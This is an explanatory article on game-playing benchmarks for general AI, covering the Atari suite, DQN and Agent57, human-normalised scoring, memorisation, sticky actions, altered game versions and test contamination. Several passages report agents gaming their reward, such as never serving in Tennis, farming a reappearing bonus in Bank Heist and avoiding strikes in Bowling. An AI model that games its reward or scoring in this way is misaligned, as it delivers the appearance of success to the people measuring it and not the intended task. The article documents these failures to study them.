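# Game-playing benchmarks for general AI: Atari, procedurally generated games and ARC-AGI-3

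## Why games became tests of general AI

A game-playing benchmark measures an AI system's ability by how it plays one or more games. The practice is nearly as old as AI research. Alan Turing considered chess an important subject for the young field, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes the learning method in Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program as arguably the world's first reinforcement learning algorithm. For decades, most game-playing programs played a single game. From about 2012, many researchers turned to large collections of video games to test whether one system could learn many different tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment, a suite of Atari games, became the model for this approach. One of the latest benchmarks is ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, whose makers keep the scored games secret.

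### How an agent learns a game

Most systems in the earlier benchmarks learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of reward. The learner is the agent, and the game or simulated world in which it acts is the environment. One example of an environment is a small platform game that Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built for experiments on human players in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). It has a character, platforms, ladders, spikes, an angry pink enemy, a key and a door.

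At each step the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an action by pressing an arrow key. The environment then returns a new picture and a number, the reward. In this game the reward is +1 when the character reaches the door after taking the key, and 0 otherwise. Reaching the door ends the game, and touching the enemy, jumping on a spike or falling off the bottom resets it. An episode is one run from the start to any of these endings.

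An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the picture and gives a probability for each key. Its choices are close to random at first. After some episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe the agent's goal, roughly, as getting as much reward as it can over the long run.

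Nobody tells the agent what a key is for. It has to find the key and then the door by chance, without dying in between, before it receives any signal to learn from. This was one reason Dubey and colleagues judged their game too large for the learning agents of 2018. Games that award points along the way are far easier to learn.

### What games offer a tester

Many video games keep a running score that can serve directly as the reward, so no human has to grade the performance. Schaul and colleagues add that game designers build in a gentle learning curve for their customers, so a weak agent still makes some progress and a tester can tell it from a hopeless one. Games are also more practical than robots, which move in real time and break. An Atari game normally runs at 60 frames a second, but *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports speeds of up to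 6,000.

According to Bellemare and colleagues, a fair test of general competence should use varied tasks, each interesting enough to resemble something an agent might meet in practice, and all made by an independent party. Independence matters because researchers who invent both a learning method and its test problems may, without noticing, invent problems that suit the method. Atari games meet this condition because the programmers who wrote them around 1980 were trying to entertain people.

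Games also let researchers compare AI models with people, who can play the same games. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 106 people play ten short games each, for two minutes a game, and gave AI models the same two minutes of game time. The best of the seven models, all released during 2025, reached 8.5% of the typical human score. Ying and colleagues also make a stronger case for games than most. They argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities, so a system that could learn any game people might invent for one another would need most of the abilities that people need. They acknowledge that their own sample of 100 casual digital games is much narrower than the full range of games people might invent.

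Breadth matters because success at one game has proved a poor guide to anything else. Schaul and colleagues recount that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators largely agreed that it had won with a simple search algorithm and a massive database, and that chess therefore did not require intelligence. Schaul and colleagues thought this was moving the goalposts, but they conceded that progress in chess had mostly not yielded the methods for real-world problems that researchers had expected. Deep Blue could not play checkers, whereas the newer aim was a single learning method that a researcher could apply to dozens of games without rewriting it for each.

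There is a theoretical version of the same aim. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent in 2007 as a weighted sum of its performance in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. Nobody can calculate this sum, because no algorithm can find K in general. As a practical substitute, Schaul and colleagues proposed writing games in a compact description language, drawing them at random with simpler ones more likely, and averaging the agent's scores. A longer test would give a more accurate estimate.

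### Skill, memory and Chollet's argument

A high score can come from skill or from a memorised solution. If nothing in the key-and-door game changes between episodes, a fixed list of key presses reaches the door every time, and an agent that has stored the list earns the same reward as one that can recognise ladders and enemies. If one ladder moves, only the agent that recognises ladders still reaches the door. People also fall back on memory. When Dubey and colleagues disguised every object in the game, many players said they could finish it only by memorising it.

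The AI researcher François Chollet turned this problem into a general argument in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). A system's skill at any fixed task depends partly on what it knew beforehand and partly on how much it has practiced, and developers control both. They can write knowledge of the task into the program or supply practically unlimited training data, so they can raise the system's skill as far as their budget allows. The score then reflects the developers' effort and spending, and is little evidence of the system's ability to cope with something new. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence should measure skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new, given what it already knows.

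Chollet also gave the idea a mathematical form. It rests on H, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which serves as a measure of how much information the output contains. The "generalisation difficulty" of a task is a ratio:

GD = H(test solution, given the best training solution) / H(test solution)

The ratio is near 0 if the training solution already contains almost everything the test calls for, and near 1 if it is of almost no help. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, found that this ratio is flawed because program lengths depend on the programming language. If the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 100, the task's difficulty is 0.01, which is very easy. In a language where both programs are a million units longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, which makes the same task about as hard as possible. Agreeing on one language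 would solve this in principle, but no algorithm can calculate H or even approximate it to within a fixed error.

Gurevich did not think this invalidated the proposal, because in his view Chollet's approach does not really depend on the formula. Test designers count something simpler, such as moves or minutes, but they still have to decide which moves to include. Schaul and colleagues wanted to ignore any reward an agent earned during a learning phase, since an agent that is penalized for every mistake may explore too cautiously and look less capable than it is. ARC-AGI-3 counts every move from an agent's first contact with a game, so its designers treat efficient exploration as part of the ability they want to measure.

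### The trouble with prior knowledge

The main objection to Chollet's measure of efficiency "given what it already knows" is that it assumes someone can establish what a system already knows. Experiments with games show how serious this objection is. Dubey and colleagues gave forty people a simple platform game without instructions. They finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty people played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable objects, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent took about 4 million inputs on either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders look like. Changing only the textures therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of roughly 1,300 to roughly 600.

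The larger key-and-door game allowed a finer analysis, with 120 new players for each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that also hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual knowledge about objects masked | 20 minutes |

Much of what looks like fast learning in people is knowledge they already have. The most valuable part is very general, such as the expectation that a distinct object is worth visiting.

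*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) reports the reverse experiment, comparing people with several programs on 90 games. One program, EMPA, has human-like ways of modelling, exploring and planning built in. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games. The paper estimates that such built-in capacities could bring a thousandfold gain. There is no agreed way to account for them when judging whether EMPA is more intelligent than an ordinary learning agent or whether its programmers simply supplied the skill in advance.

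Chollet's reply is to test only with tasks that need knowledge all contestants share, so that extra knowledge should bring little advantage. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire soon after: a sense of objects, of agents with goals, of number and of elementary geometry. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run such tests, gives written English as an example of knowledge to exclude, because requiring it would handicap any system without extensive training on text and anyone who does not speak the language.

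This answers part of the objection well, because it evens out the knowledge that the tasks require. But a person with decades of experience of the physical world and a model trained on much of the internet still start from very different places, and Gurevich notes that ARC covers only part of core knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the possibility that a test built so narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle measures aptitude for those puzzles. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Comparisons of learning efficiency between humans and machines are therefore best treated as rough, though large differences between two machines on the same unfamiliar task are harder to dismiss.

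### What a test can withhold

Testers have more control over what a system sees before the test than over what it knows. They can show the system everything in advance, or hold back chance events, levels or entire games. The key-and-door game shows what the agent must do in each case.

| Withheld until the test | In the key-and-door game | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same layout and the same enemy movements | Early Atari tests; published games such as Pokémon |
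| New random events | The enemy moves differently, or a key press registers late | Later Atari tests |
| New levels | The ladders, key and door are in new places | CoinRun and Procgen, games with algorithm-made levels; NetHack, which builds a new dungeon for each play |
| New games | The door might kill and the spikes might open it | The General Video Game AI competition; XLand, a simulated world of varied tasks; ARC-AGI-3 |

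If the test game is identical to the training game, an agent can succeed by replaying a stored list of key presses. Random events prevent this, but the agent can still memorise the layout. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) raised concerns about how researchers evaluated Atari agents, and randomness became part of the remedy. New levels require the agent to have learned something more general, such as how ladders work. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews tests of this kind, in which the agent usually trains on one set of levels and then plays a separate set with no chance to adapt. The generalisation gap is the agent's performance on the training levels minus its performance on the unseen ones. New games often require the agent to learn during the test itself, because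 the old rules may no longer hold.

It also matters whether the tester withholds the test games from the developers, the agent or both. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five Atari games and then tested them on fifty others, so they could not tailor the methods to the test games. But each agent practised for 5,000 episodes on the same game it was then scored on.

Language models complicate the scheme because their developers train them on vast collections of text and rarely disclose the contents. The training data may include test material, or material very similar to it, a problem known as contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a telling sign of contamination in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Given ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

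New puzzles do not fully solve this if they resemble old ones. Chollet argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles would still rely on memorisation, because its training data would overlap with the test. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their games private to reduce this risk.

A language model also needs a harness to play at all. This is software that feeds the model observations, stores its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. The harness that Ying and colleagues built pauses the game every second while the model decides on its next moves, so the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play the same two minutes of the game.

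Transfer means learning one game better or faster because of training on another. To measure it, a researcher trains one agent on game A and then on game B, trains a second agent on B alone, and compares their progress on B. A method that learns each of fifty games from scratch may be very general and still show no transfer.

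## The Atari suite: how it works and how agents passed human scores

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment to test this kind of generality by having one learning method start from scratch on each of dozens of games. In their first trials, in 2012, there were 15 games out of 55 on which no learning method beat trivial policies, such as holding down a single key. By 2020 one agent had outscored a professional games tester on every game in a standard list of 57. How impressive that is depends on which human the agent is compared with and how the scores are averaged.

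### What the agent sees and does

The Atari 2600 console went on sale in 1977, and programmers wrote more than 500 games for it. It has only 128 bytes of working memory, and a game cartridge typically holds two to four kilobytes. The Arcade Learning Environment runs the games on Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. Bellemare and colleagues added a layer that tracks the score and detects the end of the game, so any learning program can connect to any of the games in the same way.

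The agent receives the screen as a grid of pixels, 160 wide and 210 high, each in one of 128 colours. It then chooses one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions (eight directions and the centre) with the button pressed or not. Many of these actions do nothing in a particular game. The reward is usually the change in the score since the previous frame.

Using the score as the reward can favor doing nothing. In *Tennis*, a poor player mostly loses points, but an agent that never serves loses none. In the 2012 trials, doing nothing beat every learning method on *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*.

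### The split between tuning games and test games

Machine-learning researchers normally keep test data separate from training data, and Bellemare and colleagues wanted to do the same with games. They used five games for tuning (*Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*) and drew fifty test games at random from 123 suitable titles. They wrote that researchers would ideally run the test games once and change nothing afterwards.

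DISCO, one of their own methods, was meant to pick out the objects on the screen and sort them into classes, such as cars and chickens in *Freeway*. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the unseen ones, so it would have looked like a sound method if they had reported only the tuning games.

Later researchers dropped the split. They trained a separate network for each game in a fixed list and published the score for every game, so anyone designing the next agent knew where the last one had failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the usual defence, which is that the games look and work too differently for anyone to do well on all of them by tuning alone. This is persuasive for a handful of settings shared by all the games, but less so for years of design work aimed at a known list.

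### The deep Q-network, step by step

The suite became famous through the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2015. DQN learned from the pixels what to notice on the screen, whereas people had chosen those features, such as blocks of colour, for the 2012 methods.

The program first shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It stacks the last four of these pictures, because a single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving. It picks a new action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second at normal speed.

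The stack goes into a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters across a picture and can therefore detect the same shape wherever it appears. DQN has three such layers, followed by one that combines their results, with about 1.5 million adjustable weights in all. The output is one number for each action, called its Q-value. This is an estimate of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards:

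Q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here s is the current stack of pictures, a is the action, and each R is the reward at a later step. The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in DQN, makes distant rewards count for less. A point that arrives after 100 further steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. For nearly all of its training it also picks a random action one time in ten, since otherwise it might never discover anything better than its current habits. After each action it can compare its estimate with what happened:

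target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

θ ← θ + α × (target − Q(s, a; θ)) × ∇Q(s, a; θ)

In the first line, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new picture, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ the agent could take next. In the second line, θ is the network's weights, α is a small step size, and ∇Q is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate.

Suppose an agent is playing *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The network values a move to the left at 2.0. The agent moves left, a brick disappears for one point, and the best Q-value in the new picture is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the estimate was 0.485 too low and the update raises it slightly. The estimate for the previous picture then rises too, because that picture now leads to a more valuable position. After many updates, the value of the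 brick has spread back to the moment when the paddle hit the ball.

Earlier attempts to combine this update with neural networks were often unstable, and DQN's main contribution was two remedies. The first is a replay memory, which stores the last million steps so that the program can train on random batches of 32. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. The second is a target network, written θ⁻ in the formula, which is a copy of the main network that stays frozen for 10,000 steps at a time. Without it, every update would also shift the target used to calculate that update. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that both additions dramatically improved DQN's performance.

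Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each of their 49 games, using the same design and settings every time. Training on one game took 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. This took about a week on a single graphics processor.

### Measuring agents against a human tester

A score of 400 is excellent in *Breakout* and dismal in *Asterix*, so raw scores cannot be averaged across games. Mnih and colleagues therefore had a professional games tester play every game on the same emulator, with the sound off. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes. The average became the human score, and random play supplied the bottom of the scale:

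human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the 2015 results game by game. In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a maze full of deadly traps, the tester scored 4,367 points while random play and DQN both scored zero, so DQN's normalised score is 0%. A player may need hundreds of correct actions to reach the first reward, and an agent that explores by pressing random keys almost never reaches it.

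Mnih and colleagues counted 75% as human-level, and DQN reached it in 29 of the 49 games. It beat the tester outright in 23.

The percentages depend heavily on the tester. In *Video Pinball* the tester scored 17,298 and random play 16,257. The percentage is calculated by dividing by the gap between those two scores, which is small, so DQN's 42,684 points become 2,539%. A separate set of human scores, used in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) and many later papers, gives the human 12.1 points in *Boxing*, compared with 4.3 in the 2015 set. Switching sets cuts the same DQN result in *Boxing* from 1,707% to about 600%.

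*Seaquest*, a submarine game, is a more extreme case. Bellemare and colleagues tested a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged 156 points. Their best learning method scored 665, which is over 1,100% on a scale set by the beginner but about 3% on the scale set by the 2015 tester, who scored 20,182.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Researchers usually summarise the normalised scores as a single number, and the choice of average can determine whether an agent appears above or below human level. The table gives three averages of DQN's 49 scores. The last column shows what would happen to each if DQN had scored zero in its 24 weakest games.

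| Average | DQN's scores | With the 24 lowest set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 241% | 220% |
| Median | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Interquartile mean | 102% | 69% |

DQN's mean score is more than twice the tester's, but nearly half of the total comes from *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout*. Without those three games, the mean drops to 136%. The median is the score of the middle game and doesn't depend on how far the other scores are above or below it. DQN could have failed completely at almost half of the games without changing the median.

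The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate it, but widespread failure still lowers it. It became popular after *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended using it on the pooled training runs from all games. The paper compared eight well-known agents on 55 Atari games and found that their ranking changed with the choice of average. Two of the agents had scored more than 50 times the human level in *James Bond*, which inflated their means.

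Two training runs of the same method can end with very different scores, because chance affects the network's starting weights and what the agent finds. Yet researchers since DQN had commonly used five or fewer runs per game, because five runs across the suite take more than 1,000 days of processor time. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on a shortened version of the test and found that a dependable median needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. They concluded that some published improvements could be due to chance, and that researchers should report a range of plausible values with every average.

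*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* tested a faster version of DQN, trained for the same number of frames as the original. The faster version reached human level in 33 games, slightly more than the original. But it scored only 12,703 in *Star Gunner*, where the original scored 57,997, and 2,607 in *Frostbite*, where the original scored 328. Each figure comes from one training run, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the changes in the program.

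### From DQN to Agent57

Many of the improvements after DQN fixed specific faults in it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that its Q-values were often far too high. DQN's update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, and when the estimates contain errors, the highest one tends to be an overestimate. With 18 equally good actions and random errors of up to one point either way, the highest estimate is too high by 0.89 points on average. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value. Scores in several games had collapsed when the overestimation began, and Double DQN made learning much more stable.

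*Rainbow* (2017) combined six such improvements in one agent. One of them has the agent replay the steps it predicted worst more often than the others. Rainbow scored 428,200 in *Asterix* in a test where DQN had scored 4,359, and its median score over the suite was about twice the tester's. By the end of the decade, the standard list had 57 games. DeepMind's R2D2, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once, beat the tester in 52 of them, and DeepMind's MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, beat the tester in 51. In the remaining games, the two agents often learned almost nothing.

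In some of these games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, the agent has to complete a long sequence of actions to earn a reward. In *Skiing*, the player loses five seconds for every gate missed, but the game applies the penalty only at the bottom of the slope, so the agent has to connect a bad result with a mistake it made long before. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first agent to deal with both problems and to beat the human tester in all 57 games.

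For exploration, Agent57 relies on an idea from an earlier DeepMind agent called Never Give Up. The program pays the agent a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the current episode, and a larger one if such screens have also been rare throughout its training. The agent then learns from a combined reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The agent is rewarded only for its score when β is zero, and mostly for seeing new things when β is high. Agent57 trains 32 policies with different combinations of β and the discount factor γ.

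Novelty bonuses can interfere with scoring. Badia and colleagues demonstrated this in a room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin, where touching the coin earned a point and ended the episode. An agent scores best by walking straight to the coin, but it collects the most novelty bonuses by visiting every other square and avoiding the coin. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the value of both the game reward and the bonus, and its score-seeking policy got worse as the bonus grew. Agent57 uses a separate network for each. This change also improved performance on *Surround*, where Never Give Up had played no better than at random and the version with separate networks played almost perfectly.

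Agent57 also has a small program, called the meta-controller, that picks one of its 32 policies at the start of each episode. It records the score and favours policies that have scored well recently, while still trying the others occasionally. In some games it shifted during training from policies that explored more to ones that concentrated on points.

The same mechanism also worked for *Skiing*. With γ at 0.99, a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.004% of its size, so missing a gate barely affects the agent's choices. With γ at 0.9999, it counts for 90%. R2D2 could beat the tester at *Skiing* when Badia and colleagues fixed γ at 0.9999, but this made it unstable across the suite. Agent57 could choose a high γ for *Skiing* and a lower one for other games.

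| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the tester | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean score | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Mean, counting at most 100% per game | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Score that 95% of games exceed | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |

MuZero had higher mean and median scores than Agent57. It reached 27,469% in *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play in *Venture*. Agent57 had no such failures, which matters more than a higher average if the aim is general competence.

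Agent57 needed far more practice than the human tester, who had two hours. It passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames each, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. A successor called MEME needed far less. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME scored 41,049 in *Alien* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored only 3,094 after a billion. Badia and colleagues also measured the effect of each new component on ten difficult games from the same list of 57, which is the kind of repeated work on the test games that the original protocol tried to prevent.

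### World records and the word "superhuman"

Researchers often described agents that passed 100% as superhuman. A year before Agent57, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde objected in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) that the tester was close to a beginner. They collected the human world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale.

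They then set 100% at the record holder's score instead of the tester's. This lowered the median of Rainbow's published scores from about 200% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. DQN's 1,327% in *Breakout* becomes 46%, since the record is 864 points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the record is 1,219,200 points, the human tester would score 0.4%.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because people set these records over many hours, while researchers usually stopped the agents after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the time limit, which helped a lot in some games but hardly at all in the typical one. Under their stricter rules, which included some randomness in the controls, Rainbow's mean rose from 17% with a 30-minute limit to 25% without one, and it beat three records instead of one. Its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. Their improved version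 of Rainbow reached a median of 3.1% and beat four records. It could play a few games, such as *Atlantis*, indefinitely.

Watching the agents play also showed why they fell short. DQN and Rainbow cap every reward at one point so that the same step size works for all games. In *Bowling*, this makes a strike worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In *Bank Heist*, it kept changing levels to collect the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. People know what fuel is for before they start *River Raid*, but the agent shot the fuel tanks for points instead of picking up the fuel, which would have kept it alive for longer.

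Agent57 came after this study. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists its final scores, which are mixed when compared with the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected.

| Game | Human tester | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 on the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 742 | 49,198 | 8,647 | 585% |
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 252,890 | 251,916 | 100% |
| *Bowling* | 161 | 240 | 300 | 78% |
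| *Bank Heist* | 753 | 17,274 | 82,058 | 21% |
| *Berzerk* | 2,630 | 31,565 | 1,057,940 | 3% |
| *Asteroids* | 47,389 | 105,058 | 10,506,650 | 1% |

In some games, the agent scored higher than the best human players on record. In *Asteroids*, it more than doubled the tester's score but got only 1% of the way to the record.

World records are also an odd standard, since each belongs to one enthusiast who may have spent years on a single game, and no one holds all 58. Agent57 scored above the human tester, but it was superhuman only on particular games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes calling an agent superhuman only if it beats the records and also learns as efficiently as people do. Agent57 needed decades of practice, so it was far from meeting the second condition.

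### How researchers use the suite now

Agent57 ended the contest to beat the human tester's scores, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers have used the Atari games mainly to compare and examine learning methods. Many use only some of the games. One common choice is a set of 26 with a limit of 100,000 steps, which tests how fast an agent learns. In 2023, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter condensed the suite to five games. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both the five-game suite and the statistical work of Agarwal and colleagues.

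Scoring has become more careful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports the interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval, because a few unusually good runs can pull the ordinary mean above an agent's typical performance. Other researchers now follow Machado and colleagues in using "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose.

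The human reference has hardly changed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still defines 100% by a professional player's scores, which it credits to Mnih and colleagues. Its human scores for *Boxing* (12.1) and *Breakout* (30.5) match the 2016 table but differ from those published in 2015.

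## Did Atari agents learn the games? Memorised moves, altered games and learning speed

Agent57's scores measure how well it played 57 games, not what it learned about them. An agent can earn a high score by replaying memorised moves, relying on an accidental feature of the screen, or practising for far longer than any person would. Researchers have checked for each of these by adding randomness to the controls, changing the games after training, and cutting practice to about two hours. DQN coped well with the randomness. Most agents did badly when the games changed, even when the change made the game easier. After two hours of practice, the best agents roughly match the human tester on average but score lower in many games.

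### The Brute and sticky actions

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, each game therefore starts in the same state, and the same key presses always lead to the same result. An agent can exploit this with an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions carried out regardless of what is on the screen. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the current screen.

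Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had built to exploit this predictability. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried, and the rewards that followed, as a branching tree. Because the game never varies, it has to try an action only once at any point to find out exactly what follows. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the most valuable path and follows that path in the next episode, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It learns nothing about balls, bricks or enemies, and nothing it finds on one path helps it on another. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute still beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

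The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen. If the agent sticks with its new choice, the delay follows a simple rule:

P(the new action starts k frames late) = 0.75 × 0.25^k

The action starts on time 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time. Agents usually hold each choice for four frames, so the emulator ignores a choice completely only once in 256 times. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a small delay, but a memorised list of actions soon stops matching what is happening in the game.

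Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions for 50 million frames on each of the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had set aside for tuning.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
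| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without the randomness. Adding it cut the Brute's score by more than 60% in every game, but never cut DQN's by more than 11%. DQN was therefore responding to the screen in these games, not replaying a list of moves. Some other learning agents did rely on memorisation. Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which neural networks produced by simulated evolution in games without randomness did much worse once the experimenters added a little.

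Other ways of adding randomness are weaker or more disruptive than sticky actions. Mnih and colleagues started each DQN test episode with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. This has no effect in *Freeway*, and methods like the Brute still do well because games are fully predictable after those steps. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is disruptive in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and one wrong move can send it off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing a key before it reaches the edge.

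### Changing the game after training

Sticky actions only affect timing. An agent can pass this test and still depend on the exact colours, layout and enemy behaviour of the game it trained on. To check for this, researchers train an agent on one version of a game and test it on another.

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested a program on five variations of *Breakout*. These moved the paddle, put a wall in the middle of the screen, made half the bricks deduct points, added a target in a random position, or had the player juggle several balls. The way objects moved stayed the same. The program, called the Schema Network, trained only on the standard game and could then play the variations without further training. It learns small rules of cause and effect, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. A rule about what happens when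 a ball meets a brick still holds if the wall is somewhere else. The program transferred better than A3C, a standard learning method of the time that has no such rules. However, a separate vision system gave it a list of the objects on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that rules about objects carry over well once a program has the objects, but not that the program could have found them on its own.

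Kansky and colleagues chose their own variations, so they could have chosen ones that suited their program. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) avoided this problem by using variations that the original Atari programmers had written. Many cartridges let the player select a mode and a difficulty level, and the Arcade Learning Environment offers 414 such versions of 48 games. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other versions of those games without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of the other versions for the same number of frames.

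| Test version | Agent trained on the default version | Agent trained on the test version |
|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| *Hero*, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| *Breakout*, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 259 | 754 |
| *Space Invaders*, hidden aliens | 179 | 518 |

In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a busy road, and going up while avoiding the cars works in every version. DQN, trained on the default game, learned a narrower strategy. It scored 0.2 in one version with heavier traffic, where repeating the best single action throughout scores 5. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent on the other versions every 500,000 frames during training. In the versions with heavier traffic, its score rose at first, then fell while it was still adapting to the default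 game. This is a classic sign of overfitting, in which a network fits the details of its training examples at the expense of more general patterns.

In *Hero*, too, the agent may have memorised routes through the early mazes. It could reach the third or fourth level of the default game, but an agent placed directly at level 5 scored 82 points, even though that level introduces very little that is new.

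Farebrother and colleagues then tried to reduce overfitting with two standard methods, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalising large weights. Together, these methods raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8 in *Freeway* with heavier traffic and from 259 to 456 in *Space Invaders* with moving shields. They lowered the score in *Breakout*, and in most versions a newly trained agent still did better.

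### Easier games, lower scores

Some of these versions are harder than the default, so a lower score might only reflect the extra difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* addresses this by making games easier or changing details that should not matter. Its researchers built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 games. They had no access to the games' source code, so they altered each game by overwriting values in the console's memory while it ran.

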